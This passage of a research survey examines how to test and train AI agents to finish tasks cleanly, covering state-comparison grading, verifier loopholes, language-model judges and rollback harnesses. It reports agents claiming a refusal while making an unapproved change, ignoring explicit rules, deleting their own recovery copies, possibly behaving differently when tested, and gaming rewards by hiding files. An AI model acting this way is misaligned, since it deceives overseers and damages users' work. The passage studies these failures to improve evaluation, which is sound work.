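Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, use this method to grade 224 office tasks in simulated copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Their program saves all the data before the agent starts and again when it stops, and lists the records that the agent added, deleted or altered. It then sets aside the changes that the task requires and any in fields the designers chose to ignore. The agent fails if anything remains, or if a required change is missing:

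$$\text{unexplained} = \text{changes} \setminus (\text{required} \cup \text{ignored})$$

$$\text{missing} = \text{required} \setminus \text{changes}$$

The symbol $\setminus$ means "without". To pass, an agent must leave both sets empty.

To test cleanup, it helps to sort the unexplained changes further into residue and damage, where damage means that something that existed before is now altered or lost. Here is the result for the date example if the agent stops as soon as the test passes.

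| Difference | Required? | Class |
|---|---|---|
| One corrected line of code | Yes | Wanted |
| A new debugging script | No | Residue |
| A local server still running | No | Residue |
| A different time zone in the configuration file | No | Damage |
| The user's unsaved edits missing from their files | No | Damage |
| A new log of test results | No | Allowed, as evidence of the repair |
| New "last opened" times on several files | No | Ignored |
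| No change to the outdated documentation page | A change was required | Missing |

The tester has to list the documentation update in advance because a comparison alone won't reveal an outdated page, though it will reveal the script even if nobody expected it.

The tester also has to decide how much of the agent's environment to record. A list of the project's files would leave out a server, so the record should also include running programs, settings and anything the agent rented. Some benchmarks already collect part of this information for another purpose. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026) compares the folders before and after each task to reset them for the next one. The same comparison could show what the agent left behind, with almost no extra work.

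Without such a comparison, a checker can accept a messy result. *VeriEvolve* (2026) describes a development run in which an early version of the system's own evaluator accepted a result with eleven extra placeholder files, which an outside check then rejected. The automatic checks in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) confirm that the requested state exists, but they don't check whether anything else changed. A separate audit in that paper found that unintended changes were rare, although most of the tasks took only a few steps.

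It's also worth comparing the states after failed runs, because an agent that can't fix the date test should still stop its server. *LegacyWorld* (2026) makes this comparison for agents that operate old Windows programs.

### How AppWorld and τ-bench check for damage

AppWorld simulates nine apps, including Gmail, Amazon and the payment app Venmo. According to *ProST* (2025), it has 750 tasks, each with hand-written tests of the final database. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) examined how well these tests detect collateral damage.

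In one task, a user wants the agent to send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The tests check which tables of data changed, whether the agent edited or deleted any existing request, and whether each new request matches a coworker who owes money. But they don't count the new requests, so an agent that asks the same coworker for money twice still passes.

Abrich found this gap by deliberately adding errors to correct solutions for 48 tasks. The tests rejected all 168 runs with missing or wrong work. When Abrich repeated the last action of each solution, the tests passed six runs that had created unwanted duplicates. Checking the number of new records fixed this, and the corrected tests still passed the correct solutions. The corrected tests also passed an earlier agent run that had started playing music when the user only wanted songs added to a queue,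 because neither version checked the player.

Abrich found a different gap in WorkArena, which tests agents on office web forms. A script in the page recorded when the agent filled in a field that the task didn't mention, but submitting the form loaded a new page and erased the record. When the check ran only after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which the agent had filled in an extra field.

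The same method would suit a cleanup test. The tester could start with a perfectly finished date task, put back the script, the running server and the wrong time zone one at a time, and check that the test rejects each result.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) use a stricter rule in *τ-bench*. Their agents serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline, and at the end the whole database must exactly match the one expected outcome. The agent's messages must also contain any information the customer needed. Under this rule, any extra change to the database should make the agent fail, although Pysklo and colleagues describe τ-bench as checking only the target state and not unrelated changes. Despite this strict rule, the scorer for a later version, τ²-bench, accepted a duplicated refund in a study that Trofimov and Novikov cite. Planting errors is therefore useful even when the written rule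 looks complete.

An exact match works only if there is one right answer. Yao and colleagues wrote their customers' instructions so that each shop task had only one, and ran each task more than 40 times to find ambiguities. A cleanup test often has several acceptable endings, since an agent might delete its script or move it to the bin, and might reword the documentation page in many ways. The comparison also can't show whether the agent followed the rules along the way. For example, an agent can break the shop's policy by returning an item without asking the customer to confirm, and still pass.

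Scores on both benchmarks have risen sharply. In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of τ-bench's shop tasks and 35% of its airline tasks, and it had only about a 25% chance of completing a shop task in all eight of eight attempts. By August 2026, AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 91.9% on the shop tasks. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists it at 99.3% on τ²-bench's telephone-support tasks.

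Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld* lists pass rates on the AppWorld benchmark of 27% for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and 73% for Qwen3-14B, a small open model. Wizwand's *Task and Scenario Goal Completion on AppWorld normal (test)* lists a best result of 91.2%, from March 2026, on one of the benchmark's test sets. Stronger models have come out since, so these tests probably can't distinguish the best agents any more. The scores combine whether an agent did the requested work with whether it made unwanted changes to a database, and they don't show how often an agent cleans up.

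### What a snapshot can't see

A snapshot shows only what remains at the end. If an agent rents a server for an hour and then stops it, the list of servers looks the same before and after, but the user still has to pay. If an agent sends an email and then deletes its own copy, the recipient still has the message. To catch these effects, a tester can include bills in the comparison and log every request that leaves the test computer. If the tester can't inspect an outside service, a simulated copy is safer and easier to check.

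Some effects also arrive after the agent stops, so a snapshot taken at that moment can miss them. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, replayed recorded actions in which a service confirmed a request at once but carried it out up to a quarter of a second later. In all 150 delayed trials, the snapshot showed a failure, although the change then went through. A cleanup test could similarly fail an agent that has told a cloud company to delete a server, if the company takes a minute to do it. Casheekar and Tangirala recommend waiting for unfinished operations, or cancelling them and confirming that they have stopped. Otherwise, the tester should report the result as unresolved.

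Material an agent leaves behind can also affect the next test. Casheekar and Tangirala describe a case from the UK AI Security Institute in which one agent left instructions and files that agents in later test runs found and used, so the later scores partly reflected what the first agent had left.

The recording can miss changes. Trofimov and Novikov sampled 200 cases from AppWorld, and in 51 of them the snapshots did not show the change the agent had tried to make. In 49 of those 51, the agent's request had reached the server. At first, their recording program also skipped large tables, so shopping carts never seemed to change. They found such faults by making known changes and checking whether the snapshots showed them.

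A comparison can also flag differences that don't matter. Computers constantly update timestamps, and two correct runs may give the same new record different random identifiers. *Agent-Diff* has a list of fields to ignore, and *AgentSkiller* (2026) compares the agent's changes with those in a reference solution instead of comparing the complete final states. Replaying identical actions is a good way to find out what is safe to ignore. When Khurdi (2026) did this in *No Task Fails Every Time*, only clock times differed. Ignoring whole folders is riskier. A tester who left out the temporary folder would avoid many false alarms but miss the 107 GB that one user found there.

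Other people and programs may also change the environment during the task. A tester can run a second copy of the environment without the agent and disregard any changes that also appear there.

### Who decides that a hidden condition is real?

State comparison requires a list of wanted changes, and when conditions are unstated, someone has to write it. If that person has unusual tastes, an agent could fail for not sharing them. Researchers have used three main safeguards against this.

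| Safeguard | What it helps to establish | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewers must agree | People expect this | A preference that the reviewers happen to share |
| The agent can find evidence in the environment | The agent had a fair chance | A documented rule that nobody cares about |
| A control run states every condition | The agent is able to do it | Any achievable condition, however arbitrary |

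For *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had two independent experts review each task. The experts checked that the agent could discover the hidden requirements, that they reflected shared expectations rather than the author's quirks, and that each had a clear pass condition. The researchers kept a task only if everyone agreed. They acknowledge that the tasks reflect their own perspectives and may not represent users of other ages, cultures or technical backgrounds.

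Liu and colleagues fixed the requirements for each TiGanEval task before any agent attempted it, so nobody could add a condition after seeing what agents forgot. Human experts ran agents on every task and checked that the evidence in the project pointed to exactly one required behaviour and that no visible file stated the answer directly.

TiGanEval's full condition, in which the user states everything, is the control run. If agents fail even then, the task may be too hard or the scorer faulty, so the result isn't evidence of poor inference. But a control run can't show that any user has the requirement being tested. Suppose a tester secretly requires the agent to name every new file after a planet. Agents would pass when told and fail when not told, the same result as if they had failed to infer what a user wanted.

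Cleanup conditions are harder to support with evidence in the environment than software requirements are. Kitchens don't have written instructions to close the fridge, because everyone knows to do it. For such conditions, agreement between people matters most, and two experts are a small sample. Testers could ask a few dozen ordinary users the officious bystander's question, naming the specific action: "The agent started a server on your computer. If it's still running, would you consider the job finished?" If nearly all of them say no, stopping the server is probably a real condition of finishing the job.

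If people disagree, as they would about the log of test results, the test shouldn't treat one answer as right for everybody. It can accept either result, or provide evidence about the particular user and check whether the agent uses it.

### Can a language model do the grading?

A program can list differences, but it can't easily judge whether a rewritten documentation page is correct. Many researchers use a language model for such judgements. In *MultiVerse* (2026), the model receives a set of criteria, the agent's database changes and a human expert's changes. The model's instructions allow the agent's changes to differ from the expert's and still be correct.

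In *Implicit Intelligence*, GPT-5.2 grades each run against criteria that mostly check a specific setting or action, such as whether mono audio is on. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter compared a sample of its judgements with human annotators' and report "high agreement".

Trofimov and Novikov give more detailed figures. The two language models that looked for harm in their 200 sampled cases worked independently and agreed on 169 (84.5%). Because most of the cases were harmless, two careless graders would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

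$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the graders agreed and $p_e$ is how often they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two models scored 0.63, which implies that they would have agreed by chance in about 58% of cases.

One of the researchers also labelled 60 cases without seeing the models' answers, and matched them on 59. But all 60 came from the 161 cases in which the models had agreed on every label, so this is good evidence that the models' shared answers are reliable, but not that either model would match a person on the harder cases.

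A grader also needs to see the final state, not just the agent's messages. In Khurdi's tests, agents from one family of models made a change that needed a board's approval while saying they had refused. A grader that read only the messages would have marked this as a safe refusal. The language-model judges in Advani's study had similar trouble with confident final messages.

So it makes sense to have a program find the differences, apply fixed rules to the clear ones and send only the rest to a language model. People should then check a sample of the model's decisions, including difficult cases.

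### Why tests need paired cases

Suppose an agent deletes every file it doesn't recognise. It gets a perfect score on a test where all the unfamiliar files are its own leftovers, but fails every time if they belong to the user. A test needs both situations to distinguish good judgement from a fixed habit.

*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models on 12 tasks in which an important action, such as a booking, returned an unclear reply. Each task had two versions, one in which the action had worked and one in which it hadn't. With ordinary replies, the models completed 70 of 180 attempts. With unclear replies, they completed 67 of 180 when the action had worked and only 14 of 180 when it hadn't. Testing only the version where the action had worked would have suggested that unclear replies hardly mattered. These tasks concern stated goals, but tests of cleanup need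 the same kind of pairing.

A small experiment based on the date example could vary who made a file and whether anyone wants it. The agent needs a file of sample dates to find the bug. In half of the versions, the user made this file yesterday, and in the other half the agent has to generate it with one of the project's scripts. The filename is always the same. The project's contributor guide describes such files either as disposable or as something colleagues will reuse.

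| | The guide calls the file disposable | Colleagues will reuse the file |
|---|---|---|
| The agent made it | Delete it | Keep it |
| The user made it | Leave it alone | Leave it alone |

The agent should leave the user's disposable file alone because clearing up after the user isn't part of this task, although it could mention the file. The next table shows how agents with different habits would do if each tried all four versions once. An omission means the agent left its own disposable file behind, and over-reach means it deleted the file in any other version.

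| Habit | Omissions | Over-reach | Versions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every sample file | 0 of 1 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| Delete nothing | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| Delete everything it made | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| Delete everything disposable | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| Delete only disposable files it made | 0 of 1 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 4 |

Three of these agents each pass three of the four versions, but their faults are very different. One never cleans up, one deletes a file that colleagues need, and one deletes an old file that the user probably won't miss. The tester should therefore report omissions and over-reach separately, and list the files each agent wrongly deleted.

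A tester also needs to run each version many times. Khurdi ran nine models repeatedly on the same business tasks and found no combination of model and task that caused damage every time. On one task, Claude Opus 4.6 made a change without the required approval in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a tester would miss the problem 84% of the time with a single run and about 7% of the time with 16 runs.

### Does an agent finish better when it knows it's being tested?

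Even a carefully built test can give misleading results if the agent recognises it, perhaps from invented company names, an unusually empty computer or a conveniently placed file. If the agent then takes more care than usual, its score will overstate how well it finishes ordinary work. The score could also understate this, because an agent that has learned that graders only run the date test might see less reason to clean up in a test than in a real project.

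Advani found that agents made fewer false claims when the simulated customer could check the result. This is only an indirect hint about whether agents finish tasks properly, since the study didn't measure cleanup or whether the agents knew they were in a test.

To measure the effect directly, researchers could give an agent the same bug in two settings, one that looks like an exam and one copied from a real project with its ordinary clutter. They could ask a separate copy of the model which setting looks like a test, to confirm that the realistic one doesn't, and then compare the agent's omissions and over-reach in each. With users' permission, they could also run the same state comparison on real jobs to see what the agent leaves behind on users' computers.

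## How can agents be made to finish properly?

When a test shows that an agent leaves its servers running, developers can tell the agent to stop them, build a harness that stops them without the agent's help, or train the agent to stop them without being told. An instruction is the easiest of these to try, since it takes only a sentence or two.

### Telling the agent to clean up

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, explains that Claude sometimes writes files as a scratchpad while working on code, which can improve the result. Developers who don't want these files left behind can tell Claude to remove any temporary files, scripts or helper files at the end of the task.

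This instruction covers the debugging script in the date example, but not processes or settings, so an agent could follow it exactly and still leave the server running and the time zone changed. The agent also has to decide which files are temporary, and it's unclear from the instruction whether the log of test results counts.

Other sample instructions in the guide are meant to prevent overreach. One tells Claude to ask before deleting files and not to discard unfamiliar files that may be someone's unfinished work. Another tells it that a bug fix doesn't need the surrounding code cleaned up. If a developer pastes all of these into one prompt, the agent has to work out whether it needs permission to delete its own script. The developer could avoid this by limiting the deletion rule to files the agent didn't create.

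A sample instruction in Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* tells the model to suggest, rather than do, any cleanup or documentation the task didn't call for. The outdated documentation page in the date example is a borderline case, because the user asked only for a working date test, but the agent's fix made the page wrong.

The same guide has the closest thing to a measurement. Fable 5.1 sometimes fixed nearby code that nobody had mentioned, or committed more test files than a change needed. Anthropic then told it to report such problems without fixing them, and not to turn its temporary checks into permanent test files. Anthropic reports that unrequested additions and committed test code dropped "substantially", with no measurable change in task success, but gives no figures. The result also covers only what the model committed, so a script left uncommitted in the user's folder wouldn't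 count.

### Checking before stopping

A developer can also tell an agent to check its work before it finishes. Anthropic recommends telling Claude to verify its answer against stated criteria, and reports that this reliably catches errors, especially in code and maths. Claude Opus 5 is an exception because it already checks its work, and the extra instruction makes it check too much.

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic suggests a different check. Before stopping, the model rereads the last paragraph of its message and carries out any plan or promise it finds there. This would catch an agent that writes "I'll stop the server" and then ends its turn, but not one that has forgotten the server.

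The checklist in SE-ML's guide focuses more on cleanup, covering temporary files, debugging code, outdated comments and merged branches. The guide recommends cleaning up after each step, after each task and at regular intervals. Teams could measure whether this works by counting how often leftover debugging code reaches the finished project, but the guide gives no results.

Its advice to find temporary files by name endings such as ".tmp" and ".bak" could also cause over-reach, because many people use ".bak" for backup copies they want to keep. In a test by Zhong and colleagues, a cleanup command that deletes ".bak" files counts as damage.

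Agents don't always follow such rules. In 56 of the 290 reports of misused files that Zhong and colleagues studied, an agent broke an explicit instruction. In 38 of these the agent had the instruction and ignored it, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of its context, with some reports in both groups. One agent explained that it gets absorbed in the problem and will "skip the step of checking the rules".

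Better summaries may help keep agents from forgetting instructions. When a harness summarises long sessions, Anthropic recommends asking Fable 5.1 to preserve the user's constraints exactly, along with anything still open or promised. A developer could also have the summary list everything the agent has created, started or changed, with the earlier value of each setting.

But adding more rules doesn't always help. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes how the company removed over 80% of the standing instructions in its coding agent, Claude Code, for its newer models. One old rule was to avoid intermediate files and not to write planning documents unless the user asked for them. Anthropic found that such rules were wrong for some requests and often conflicted with one another, and that newer models could use their judgement instead.

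The company saw no measurable loss on its coding evaluations after the change. That doesn't show that the newer models clean up unprompted, because the evaluations may not have counted leftover files.

### Does a written list avoid the real problem?

An agent that is told to stop every server doesn't have to infer that condition, so its score isn't good evidence of inference. Researchers who want to measure inference should leave such instructions out. The distinction matters much less to users, who want the server stopped and don't care how the agent knew to do it. The harness developer can write the instructions once for thousands of users, who can then keep making two-line requests.

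Even with a list of conditions, the agent has to infer some things. For example, an agent told to "restore any setting you changed" must work out whether a time zone it changed is part of the fix. The writer of the list will also have missed some conditions, and the agent may assume they were left out on purpose.

Giving the reason for an instruction may help an agent handle cases the instruction doesn't mention. Anthropic advises a developer who wants no ellipses in Claude's answers to explain that a speech program will read the answers aloud and can't pronounce ellipses. Claude can generalise from that explanation. For cleanup, a developer might write, "The user will go on working on this computer, so don't leave anything they would have to find and undo." That sentence covers scripts, servers and settings, though it doesn't settle whether this user wants the log.

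### Making the harness clean up

The harness can do the cleanup so the agent doesn't have to remember it. For example, the harness can run the agent on a copy of the project inside a container, then delete the container when the task ends. This removes the debugging script, the local server and the altered time zone, even if the agent crashes. It also protects the user's unsaved edits, because the agent never touches the originals.

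The harness still has to copy the result back, and somebody has to decide what the result should include. If the harness copies only changes to existing files, the user gets the corrected line but loses any useful new file, such as a test that would catch the bug if it returned. If it copies everything, the user also gets the debugging script.

YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, lets the user make this decision at the end. It stores the agent's changes separately and leaves the original files untouched, but the agent sees the project with its changes applied. When the agent finishes, the user can review the changes and accept or reject them. After each command, the agent sees which files have changed and can return to an earlier state. Returning doesn't erase the history of what the agent tried, so the user can still inspect it.

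Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight, although nobody had told it to look for any. It accepted the damage as normal in the other three, including one where a deployment script deleted the source code. The user could still have rejected those changes, because none of them had reached the original files.

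On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. It needed the user's permission an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it.

These tests involved commands that destroyed too much, not agents that left things behind. YoloFS would list the debugging script alongside the corrected line, but a user who accepted everything without reading the list would add both to the project. YoloFS also manages only files, so the server would keep running.

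*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves an agent's files, its running programs and its position in a series of changes to a remote database. When the agent returns to a saved state, the system restores the files and programs and reverses the later database changes one by one. It can reverse them because a program between the agent and the database records the old contents before each change.

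Saving states this way added about 1% to the time taken by nine system administration tasks, under 3% for 16 software configuration tasks and 3% for 50 database tasks. A simpler method that saved everything each time added 20% for the first group and 59% for the second. Guo and colleagues also report a fifteenfold improvement in task quality, but that result comes from a Mario game in which the agent could retry from saved positions, and it doesn't concern cleanup.

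Returning to the state at the start of the date task would remove the script and the server, but it would also undo the repair. The system doesn't erase what the agent has learned, though, so the agent could make any changes it needs to find the bug, return to the starting state, and then apply only the one-line correction. It wouldn't have to remember each leftover. Before returning, it would have to copy the log of test results somewhere safe, and it would still have to update the documentation page. Guo and colleagues didn't test this use.

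The table shows what each design could do about different effects.

| What the agent did | Disposable container | YoloFS | Planarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote a debugging script | Removes it | Holds it back until the user decides | Removes it on return to an earlier state |
| Started a local server | Stops it | Leaves it running | Stops it on return to an earlier state |
| Changed a remote database | No effect | No effect | Reverses supported changes |
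| Rented a server | No effect | No effect | Refuses the request, if it can see it |
| Read a password | Can't undo it | Can ask the user first, but can't undo it | Can't undo it |

Planarian's prototype can reverse only database operations, and it blocks other requests to outside services. But it handles only requests that go through its own intermediary program, so an agent that contacted a service some other way could still leave changes behind. It also assumes that nobody else is changing the same data.

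Developers should keep saved states where the agent can't delete them. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent deleted many files and then crashed, destroying the saved copies it needed for recovery.

A harness can also tell the agent what has changed and let it decide what to do. Just before the agent stops, the harness could compare the computer's current state with its earlier state and send a message such as "The server you started is still running." This could work well, since nearly all the agents in Yang and colleagues' study corrected a violation once a message pointed it out, though the rules in that study weren't about cleanup.

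### Rewarding a clean finish

No harness can determine from a list of files whether a bank wants to keep a log. Several kinds of training might improve an agent's judgement in such cases.

The most direct is to calculate a reward from the final state. After each practice task, a program compares the environment before and after, and scores the differences:

$$\text{reward} = g - \lambda r - \mu d$$

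Here $g$ is 1 if the agent reached the stated goal and 0 if it didn't, $r$ is the number of leftovers, and $d$ is the number of things it damaged or wrongly deleted. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the penalty for each kind of mistake.

A graded checklist scores each condition separately, with a language model judging the ones that a program can't check. An agent that meets four of five conditions then gets a higher reward than one that meets three, whereas an all-or-nothing reward would give both zero.

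Developers could also learn from users' corrections. If a user writes "delete that test script", developers can train the agent to delete such scripts without being asked. But users don't complain about a server left running if they never notice it, so a lack of complaints doesn't show that the agent finished properly. A correction from the hobbyist who dislikes logs would also be bad training for an agent at the bank.

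The last method creates practice tasks by removing information from complete ones. Liu and colleagues built a system, TiGanTrans, that produces their benchmark's tasks this way. One model lists a task's requirements and invents a user who knows only some of them, making sure the agent can discover the rest from the project. A second model builds the task, and a third checks it for contradictions and leaked answers. A fourth looks for defects by running agents on the task with complete and incomplete requests. Human experts then review the result.

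To give agents practice in cleaning up, developers could start with a request to fix the date test, delete the script, stop the server and restore the time zone. They would then shorten the request to the first item but keep the checks for all four. The difficulty, as in testing, is that projects seldom contain evidence of such conditions.

Each method has a related trial, but none of these trials trained an agent to clean up.

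| Method | Closest trial | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from the final state | Developers commonly reward agents for passing tests | Whether rewarding a clean final state works |
| Graded checklist | Cognition's FrontierCode scores finished work this way, sometimes including which files to delete | Whether training on such scores improves cleanup |
| Users' corrections | In *Learning to Commit*, an agent wrote notes on how its work differed from what developers accepted | Whether such notes reduce leftovers, and not just unnecessary code |
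| Removing stated requirements | Liu and colleagues used it to test agents and propose it for training | Whether training on such tasks works at all |

### What an agent might learn instead

An agent can avoid leaving files behind by never creating any, even when they would help. Suppose that writing a debugging script raises its chance of fixing a bug from 60% to 75%, and that each script it leaves behind costs 0.5. (These numbers are invented.)

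| Share of scripts it leaves behind | Average reward if it writes scripts | Average reward if it never does |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Writing scripts and then deleting them is the best policy in the long run. But an agent that starts out leaving 90% of its scripts behind would immediately do better by not writing any, and it would then get no practice at deleting them. Developers could avoid this by starting with a small penalty for each script left behind. With a penalty of 0.1, even the untidiest agent in the table would earn 0.66 with scripts, so it would keep writing them while it learned to delete them.

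An agent could also learn to delete too much. Suppose it loses 5 points for deleting a user's file and half a point for leaving one of its own leftovers, and that 95 of every 100 unfamiliar files in its practice tasks are leftovers. Deleting all 100 without checking loses 25 points, while leaving them all loses 47.5, so training would favour deletion. If half of the unfamiliar files in real folders belonged to the user, deleting them all would lose 250 points per 100 files, while leaving them all would lose 25. Practice tasks therefore need plenty of users' files that look like leftovers, so that the agent has to check who made them.

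If the comparison covers only the project folder, an agent might also learn to move its script somewhere else. The folder would look clean, but the user would have a stray file where they were less likely to look.

A household example shows how an agent can learn to do no more than its score requires. *GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that improves agents without changing the model itself. After a batch of practice tasks, a language model studies the failures and writes short instructions, called skills, which the harness gives the agent in later tasks. The method tests each change to the skills on earlier tasks and keeps it only if it fixes more failures than it causes and doesn't break any more of the tasks that used to succeed.

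On ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, this raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate from 23.3% to 51.7%. One of the skills includes an instruction to wash an object before putting it away only if the request mentions cleaning, because doing so otherwise "wastes the step budget".

The skill concerns washing an object, such as a spatula, not tidying up after the agent's own work. Its warning is sensible on this benchmark, where the agent has a limited number of steps and the request states when an object must be clean. But it would be bad advice for a request that only implies a clean cup, like some of those in *TaskGround*. Moll and colleagues chose this skill to illustrate the format, so it doesn't show how often their method produces such warnings.

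The same method might produce useful cleanup skills if leaving the tap running counted as a failure, because the model that writes the skills would then see those failures and try to prevent them.

### Would tidy habits carry over to new settings?

Developers can't train an agent on every kind of task, so ideally an agent that learns to delete its leftover scripts from software projects would also turn a phone's volume back down and close a fridge it has opened. There is no direct evidence on whether it would, and studies of whether other behaviours carry over to new tasks give mixed results.

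In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tested how well alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave well, carries over to different situations. They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explains how Claude should act and why, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but did not improve results in separate audits.

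This work didn't study cleanup, but if cleanup works the same way, an agent trained on thousands of practice tasks with leftover scripts might do well on similar tests and still forget to shut down its servers. Training the agent on why people care about cleanup might help more, for example by having it advise someone whose helper left a rented server running for a month.

Lindsey (2026) is less optimistic about such training in general, writing in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey isn't discussing cleanup either, and forgetting a server may have more to do with attention than character.

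Some narrower skills do carry over, as Trinh and colleagues found when they trained a model to ask better questions. Moll and colleagues found that written skills can transfer between similar environments. Skills from one medical records benchmark raised gpt-oss-120b's score on a closely related one from 61.1% to 78.1%. The same skills lowered the average score on a third medical records benchmark, which had different tools, from 51.5% to 47.2%, because they included instructions to make requests in the wrong format.

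A cleanup skill could fail in the same way. A skill that gives the exact command for stopping a server on one system may be useless on another. The instruction "end whatever you started" applies to both, but the agent has to work out how to do it. To find out which kind of training carries over, developers could train one copy of a model on cleanup cases alone and another on the same cases with reasons, then test both on phone settings and in simulated kitchens, which neither copy had practised.
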